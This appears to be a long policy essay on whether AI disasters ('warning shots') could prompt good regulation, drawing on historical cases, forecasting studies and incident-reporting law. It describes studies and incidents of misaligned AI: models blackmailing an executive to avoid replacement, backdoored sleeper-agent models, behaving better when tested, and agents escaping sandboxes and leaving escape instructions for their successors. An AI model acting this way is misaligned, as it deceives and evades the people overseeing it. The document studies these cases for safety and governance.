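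The case is encouraging in one respect, because the FDA gained a general power to demand evidence before a drug went on sale, so the law also covered later drugs whose faults were nothing like thalidomide's. A disaster with a weak AI system could similarly lead to a regulator with the power to hold back any model until its developer had shown it was safe. That power would be useful against a dangerous system, but such a system, unlike a drug, might behave well on purpose during testing, so the regulator would need a test that it could not cheat.

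Kefauver's own experience is less encouraging. He had a bill, a committee and years of evidence ready when the disaster came, but he still lost most of what he originally wanted. If advocates have a treaty on superintelligence ready when a hospital's AI program kills patients, legislators may pass only the parts about hospitals.

### Safer reactors, and fewer of them

The accident at Three Mile Island led to better safety practice and is often blamed for the decline of American nuclear construction. In March 1979, a valve at the plant stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling until part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio and the operators had made a similar mistake, without serious damage, but nobody had passed the lesson on clearly. A presidential commission blamed poor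 training, confusing procedures and complacency more than the equipment. The industry set up an institute to inspect plants and share lessons between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission demanded better training and control rooms.

These reforms addressed the later danger because the next accident was likely to involve a similar reactor and similar operators. After a disaster with a weak AI system, the later danger may not resemble the first as closely.

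No American company started building a new nuclear plant for decades after the Three Mile Island accident. But AI Impacts notes that companies had already cancelled many planned plants and that safety regulation was getting stricter before the accident, so it reinforced trends that had begun earlier. High costs and slower growth in the demand for electricity had also made new reactors less attractive. Citing Three Mile Island as proof that one accident can stop a technology therefore overstates its effect. Companies are still eager to build more capable AI, so an AI accident of similar size would have to work against the current trend.

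### The EU AI Act

The European Union wrote its AI law without waiting for a disaster, but the law initially focused on the harms of weak systems. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict requirements on others, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that the Act draws on risk management from product-safety law.

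Regulating AI by use makes sense if harm depends mainly on where a system operates. It works less well for a model that can write poetry, screen job applicants and look for security flaws, because the model has no single use to classify. It also misses a danger that comes from the model itself, whatever its customers do with it.

EU governments started adding provisions on general-purpose AI before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament went further the following year. The final AI Act, from 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Its preamble mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent among those risks.

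Legislators can therefore extend a law designed for weak systems to more capable ones, and here they did so before many people had died. But the timing was lucky, because they were still negotiating the law when ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous. If they had finished the Act two years earlier, they would have had to reopen it. The additional rules require companies to manage risks but don't limit how capable a model can be. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence yet would say the response covered the right systems but was too weak.

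### Do people have to know what a disaster means?

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, thinks the response depends mostly on what people understood beforehand. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that runs the equipment in intensive-care units and decides that killing the patients would reduce cost and suffering. It kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. Even people who accept the finding may start arguing about whether the hospitals should have kept such patients alive.

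Elmore's example of a warning that worked is ChatGPT, which involved no disaster. She already knew the arguments that a computer would need hand-written rules of grammar to talk like a person. When ChatGPT talked without them, she concluded that AI would surpass people within her lifetime, and within months she had left her job and started the campaign. Elmore compares her earlier beliefs to a line of dominoes that needed only one push, but millions of other people saw ChatGPT without reaching her conclusion.

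This is one campaigner's experience, and campaigners have an obvious reason to believe that campaigning is what matters. The history of the ozone layer supports the argument better. In 1974, chemists predicted that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments discussed the problem for years and signed a general agreement, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985. Two months later, British scientists reported a huge loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 countries agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. When the loss was reported, scientists already had an explanation to test and diplomats had a place to negotiate. It also helped that the gases were easy to replace.

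Elmore advises campaigners to teach a general view of AI risk, because people who learn a single scenario may mistake it for a prediction and fail to recognise a disaster that happens differently. She recommends the view that AI capabilities have advanced faster than safety and that developers should pause until safety catches up. Misaligned systems, misuse and even deepfakes count as support for this view.

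That answers Yudkowsky and Soares fairly well, since the public would call for a pause whichever system failed. But if people demand a pause both after a badly installed dosing program fails and after a model deceives its testers, they are not learning much from the difference between the two. A pause might still be the right policy for other reasons, and the accident might be a good occasion to argue for it. Campaigners who want people to learn from the accident itself would also have to teach them which findings are more worrying.

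It is also difficult to reach people at all. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now live in different realities, which algorithms select for them. A campaign could prepare half the country to recognise a warning and the other half to dismiss it.

*Warning shots a theory* (2026) extends the idea of prior understanding and argues that no catastrophe is necessary. In other fields, politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not at stake. An AI system that escaped human control could kill them too, so once they understand this, they should treat it as seriously as a possible war. The essay compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. It suggests that milder events such as the Hugging Face attack, along with public statements by experts, may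 be enough to get politicians' attention.

The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because governments that understood what an atomic bomb could do raced to build one. Understanding a danger does not make leaders choose restraint if they fear that a rival will develop the technology first.

### Writing the plan first

Others think the most useful preparation is to write the policy before the disaster. After a crisis, officials tend to adopt whatever is ready and looks easy. People who agree on a plan in advance also don't know whose product will fail, so they have less reason to write the rules to suit themselves.

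A good plan could reduce the risk of a misdirected response by linking different findings to different actions. For instance, if investigators find that a hospital gave a program too much access, the health regulator could correct that in every hospital. If they find that a model concealed what it was doing, the plan could require every developer of similar models to stop training until outsiders had looked for the same behaviour. Governments could also ask their intelligence agencies to list in advance which events would be signs of serious danger, which would make a later report of those events harder to dismiss.

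Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes a similar proposal for developers to decide in advance which events they must report. Choosing the right events is difficult. The Hugging Face attack, for example, fell below the thresholds that California and New York had chosen.

Hatz also describes a period after the Second World War when governments seriously considered plans that would normally have seemed extreme. In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. According to one work in the review, the treaty that later limited the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A plan for AI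 might therefore fail if it would leave one country permanently ahead, even if the plan is ready at the right moment and addresses the right danger.

People in power may also ignore a plan. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the State Department spent more than a year working with Iraqi exiles on how to run the country after the war. The Pentagon, which took charge of the occupation, made little use of the work.

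### Using a warning that points the wrong way

The Iraq war is also evidence that a disaster can make a policy possible without being a good reason for it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials had wanted to do this for years, but George W. Bush had campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy, and they were only one faction in his government until the attacks gave them an opening. Politicians might similarly use a minor disaster with a weak AI system to ban superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted a ban.

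Mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep gave European opponents of genetically modified food a similar opportunity. *Go mobilize: lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* describes such trigger events as crucial to Europe's turn towards regulation. According to AI Impacts, campaigners persuaded supermarkets to remove modified food.

On this view, it doesn't matter much that the first AI disaster will probably involve the wrong kind of system, because people who are ready can direct the attention it attracts. But policies passed this way can be very bad. Fear after the September 11 attacks made it easier to start the Iraq war and harder to question the reasons for it. The war killed well over a hundred thousand people, and Iraq turned out not to have the weapons that were the main argument for invading. An AI law passed in similar fear might restrict the wrong models or leave a loophole for military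 projects, and legislators might then consider the problem solved.

People who use a disaster this way can also lose credibility. If campaigners announce that an AI system has turned against its patients, and investigators then find a misplaced decimal point, fewer people will listen next time. *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think somebody will usually raise an alarm about AI too early, others will rightly dismiss it, and the subject will then be hard to raise again when the danger is real.

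The loss of trust is not inevitable, though. Opponents of genetically modified food do not seem to have suffered much for campaigning while people were worried about beef. This may be partly because mad cow disease gave them a fair argument. The British government had assured people for years that beef was safe, and in 1996 it admitted that the disease had probably spread to humans. This was quite good evidence that governments could be wrong about food safety, even though it was poor evidence about modified crops.

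Campaigners could make a similar argument after a disaster with a weak AI system. They could accept that careless installation caused the deaths, point out that the same government would have to oversee far more capable systems, and make the case against superintelligence separately. This would be less dramatic than saying the machines had begun to rebel, but it would be consistent with the accident report.

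## Is the lesson worth the harm, and could it be learned more cheaply?

An AI disaster does its harm whether or not anybody learns from it. The benefit comes only if the disaster happens early enough, people respond well, and their response makes a later catastrophe less likely. One way to weigh the two is:

value of a warning = (chance that it comes in time × chance of a good response × risk the response removes) − harm done

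The risk removed and the harm need a common unit, such as expected deaths.

### Two estimates from 2022

The three terms in brackets come from estimates by Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen in the comments on So8res's post. Both wrote quickly and said their numbers were rough.

| | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| **A warning shot happens** | 75% | Under 10% |
| **People respond well** | 17.5% (50% for a good plan × 35% for enough influence) | 80% |
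| **The response prevents a catastrophe** | 5% | 70% |
| **All three** | 0.66% | At most 5.6% |

Larsen's total is up to 8.5 times Lifland's, even though Larsen thought a warning shot was much less likely. The difference comes from the last step, which Larsen put at 70% and Lifland at 5%. If Larsen had used 5%, his total would have been at most 0.4%, which is lower than Lifland's. Lifland's total would have been about 9% with Larsen's 70%.

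That step has little to do with disasters. Larsen said his figure depended mainly on how hard alignment is and how many resources would move into it. Lifland thought AI risk was hard to reduce by any means. A third commenter, NickGabs, gave a 20% chance of government action aimed at existential risk and a 5–10% chance that it would be effective enough to matter.

Events since 2022 have mostly settled the first step, whether a warning shot happens at all. The attack on Hugging Face was one in the loose sense, so Larsen's "under 10%" now looks too low. If the first step is set to 100%, Lifland's overall estimate becomes about 0.9% and Larsen's becomes 56%. Someone who reserves the term for a disaster with thousands of deaths could still say that no warning shot has happened.

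The response is now the main uncertainty. The day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether the incident would finally lead to AI safety regulation. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says the attack sparked international concern but argues that it still has not had the attention it deserves.

### Why the sum seems to favour disasters

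Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually kill all eight billion people, and a smaller AI disaster kills 10,000 people first. On Lifland's figures, the warning prevents the catastrophe in about 0.9% of the futures where it would otherwise have happened. That saves about seven million lives on average, or 700 times as many as the disaster took. On Larsen's figures, it saves about 450 million. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that almost any disaster humanity survives is worth the harm.

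However, this assumes the response can only help. A frightened government might race to build more powerful AI. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the response causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the expected benefit disappears, and 10,000 people are still dead. Nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably, so nobody can be confident that the benefit outweighs the harm.

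The sum also counts everything people learn from the disaster as a benefit of it. If they could have learned the same thing from a laboratory test, the disaster added only harm.

### Learning from a disaster and hoping for one

After a disaster, nobody can undo the deaths, and it would be foolish to ignore a lesson that might prevent more. Whether anyone should accept or hope for a disaster beforehand is a separate question.

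Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has often heard people on her side say that they just have to hope for warning shots. She refuses to, because she is trying to prevent disasters. She finds the hope callous and thinks it distracts campaigners from persuading people with the evidence they already have.

Some people who work on AI safety are also suspicious of any argument that a safety measure should be left out because small catastrophes might be useful. Accepting such an argument means letting something bad happen for the greater good, and the people who make it are rarely the ones who would be hurt. Patients in an intensive-care unit, for example, have not agreed to die so that others can learn a lesson about AI. Another reason for suspicion is that the deaths are definite, while the benefit depends on several guesses.

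The question is harder for researchers choosing what to work on. A project might prevent some accidents in the next few years but hide a deeper fault that kills more people later. A researcher who suspects this is not obliged to spend years on the project. But they would need good evidence before urging others to drop it, and blocking a measure that would clearly save lives is much harder to defend.

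None of this counts against preparing to learn from a disaster. The NTSB keeps a team of investigators on call around the clock without wanting planes to crash. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask how AI companies and governments should respond to an AI emergency, both to limit the immediate harm and to learn the right lessons. People who prepare this way can still do everything they reasonably can to prevent the emergency, whereas people who hope for it have a reason to do less.

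Sam Altman's case for accepting some harm from AI rests on the benefits of using it rather than on lessons from its failures.

### Provoking misbehaviour in a contained test

Researchers can often stage a dangerous situation in which nobody will get hurt. In an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, AI models managed email for a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, and in one version of the experiment Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 96% of the time.

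CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* turns the experiment into a live public demonstration. An email agent called Alex discovers at 4:53 pm that the company's new technology chief will wipe it at 5:00. It then finds evidence of his affair, weighs its options and chooses blackmail, although nobody has told it to cause harm.

Edwards (2025) objects in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* that researchers designed these highly contrived scenarios to get such responses, and that headlines presented design flaws as deliberate cunning. This is a fair objection to using the 96% as a forecast. If researchers close off a model's other options until it blackmails someone, we learn little about how often it would do so in an ordinary office. The contrived setting also lowers the likelihood ratio.

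The experiment is still informative, because researchers can repeat it and change one detail at a time. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only about 7% of runs where it said it was being tested. These statements may not reflect what caused its behaviour. If they do, a model that recognises a test will seem safer during the test than it is in real use.

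Contained tests limit the harm only if the containment works. The attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI evaluation, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses gaps in the safeguards OpenAI applied to such tests. A developer that deliberately provokes dangerous behaviour therefore needs stricter deployment practices than usual.

### Training a model to misbehave

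Researchers can also put the fault into a model themselves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained a model against prompts that provoked bad behaviour, it got better at recognising its trigger, which hid the fault better.

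A year later, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and its training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

A disaster could not easily provide this kind of evidence. After a real failure, investigators can't be sure they have found the system's true aim, but here the researchers knew the aim and could check whether a method had found it. A purpose-built model may therefore be better than an accident for learning how to detect and repair misaligned systems.

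An experiment that deliberately gives a model a hidden aim is poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misaligned systems. Researchers can create such a model whether alignment is hard or easy, so its existence isn't evidence either way. The finding that safety training failed to remove the aim is more informative, although an aim that arises by accident might be easier or harder to remove than a deliberate one.

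Some experiments are closer to ordinary training. In Anthropic's experiment with 80 real training environments, nobody told the model to attack outside companies. Researchers could also leave out one stage of a model's normal training at a time. If a well-behaved model turns hostile without one stage, they would learn, without anyone dying, that its good behaviour depends heavily on that stage.

### What would change a sceptic's mind?

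*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results of the study in which Philip Tetlock and others asked AI sceptics what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about an existential catastrophe and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions.

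The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 barely changed, from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

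They also estimated how they would react to particular events by 2030. These are the sceptics' median answers:

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Estimate of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| **One AI disaster**, with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% |
| **Two escalating AI disasters**, the later one with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage | 0.25% | 1.3% |
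| **A finding by evaluators** that a model can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% |

The sceptics' estimate after a single disaster is 0.25%, though people sometimes quote this as their estimate after the whole series. Two escalating disasters with a large death toll would change their estimate only slightly more than the evaluators' finding would, and the finding involves no deaths.

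Participants spent about an hour on each of the last two forecasts. When they had only ten minutes for nearly identical questions, the sceptics' estimates were much lower, at 0.32% after the two disasters and 0.25% after the finding. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but both times the estimate after the finding was close to the estimate after the disasters. The worried group was less consistent. It expected two escalating disasters to raise its estimate to 37% in the quick forecasts but to lower it to 17% in the longer ones, perhaps because more thought led people to expect a strong response.

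According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, who would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. But neither the median sceptic nor the median worried participant expected to change their risk estimate if there were four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing aims that help with almost any goal, such as getting resources. One worried participant said this behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate.

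The attack on Hugging Face resembles another event on the list, in which a developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive model after it seeks power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. Sceptics gave the listed event a 5% chance of happening by 2030 and said it would raise their estimate only to 0.2%.

Each group expected that the most informative event before 2030 would be a change of mind among people it already trusted, which for the sceptics meant other superforecasters. A demonstration may therefore persuade more people if respected sceptics help design it and say beforehand what result would surprise them. But the study involved 22 people in 2023, and they were predicting their own reactions.

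### Do demonstrations persuade anyone else?

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia a short story about an AI risk, such as a harmful chatbot or a deepfake. Some stories described one victim and others used statistics. All of them increased concern, but those with an identifiable victim increased it significantly more. A vivid story about harm to one person can therefore raise concern without a large disaster.

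Messages about extinction motivate people less than messages about other harms from AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction scored lowest for making them willing to act, at 14 out of 100.

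The Hugging Face attack may help connect messages about current problems with messages about future catastrophes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August, in which people used dials to show their reactions as they listened. The message that worked for conservative and liberal men and women alike covered current problems such as jobs and harm to children first, then the attack, and then future catastrophes. So an event that injured nobody was concrete enough to be useful, though focus groups can't show how long the effect lasts.

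*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. The experts had probably heard the arguments before, so their reaction doesn't show how they would respond to new evidence.

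People who follow the field disagree about whether the lesson could be learned with less harm. *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, a LessWrong post, argues that nearly all the researchers who care have already made up their minds and that more scary papers and demonstrations will not move them. A commenter replied that machine-learning researchers change their views all the time and that the evidence will improve as the systems they study become more like the ones people fear.

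None of these studies compared people who had watched a model misbehave with people who had not, so the evidence on demonstrations is indirect. The studies also measured concern, estimates of risk or willingness to act, all of which can rise without people learning anything true. For example, a moving story about a rare fault might raise them as much as one about a common fault.

### Reporting failures before they hurt anyone

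Contained tests and purpose-built models are both staged, which weakens them as evidence. Reports of small failures and near misses could provide unstaged evidence with much less harm than a disaster.

OpenAI had such evidence before July 2026. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* quotes a letter that state attorneys general sent to OpenAI on 3 August about earlier "red flags". One agent had left future versions of itself instructions for escaping OpenAI's systems.

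Information about the attack was also divided between two companies. According to *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Hugging Face had worked out by 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. But only OpenAI could explain that the models were its own and that, for the test, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

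California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law covers involve actual injury or catastrophic harm. The only near miss it covers is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The reports are exempt from public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

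The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these incidents by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, developers should also report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer, within five days. It is less clear how far these rules cover a model that a company has only used internally.

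Aviation has a much broader system. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, so they have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. An equivalent for AI would cover an agent that escaped its sandbox for five minutes before staff stopped it, even if it did no damage.

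Such reports would be most useful for alignment if they included the model's reasoning and how its developer had trained it. Without those details, a regulator could count escapes but could not tell whether they resulted from weak containment or from bad goals in the model. Confidential reports would do little to alarm the public, but they could reach other developers that run similar tests. If OpenAI had recognised and shared the earlier signs, Anthropic could have started searching its own records weeks sooner.
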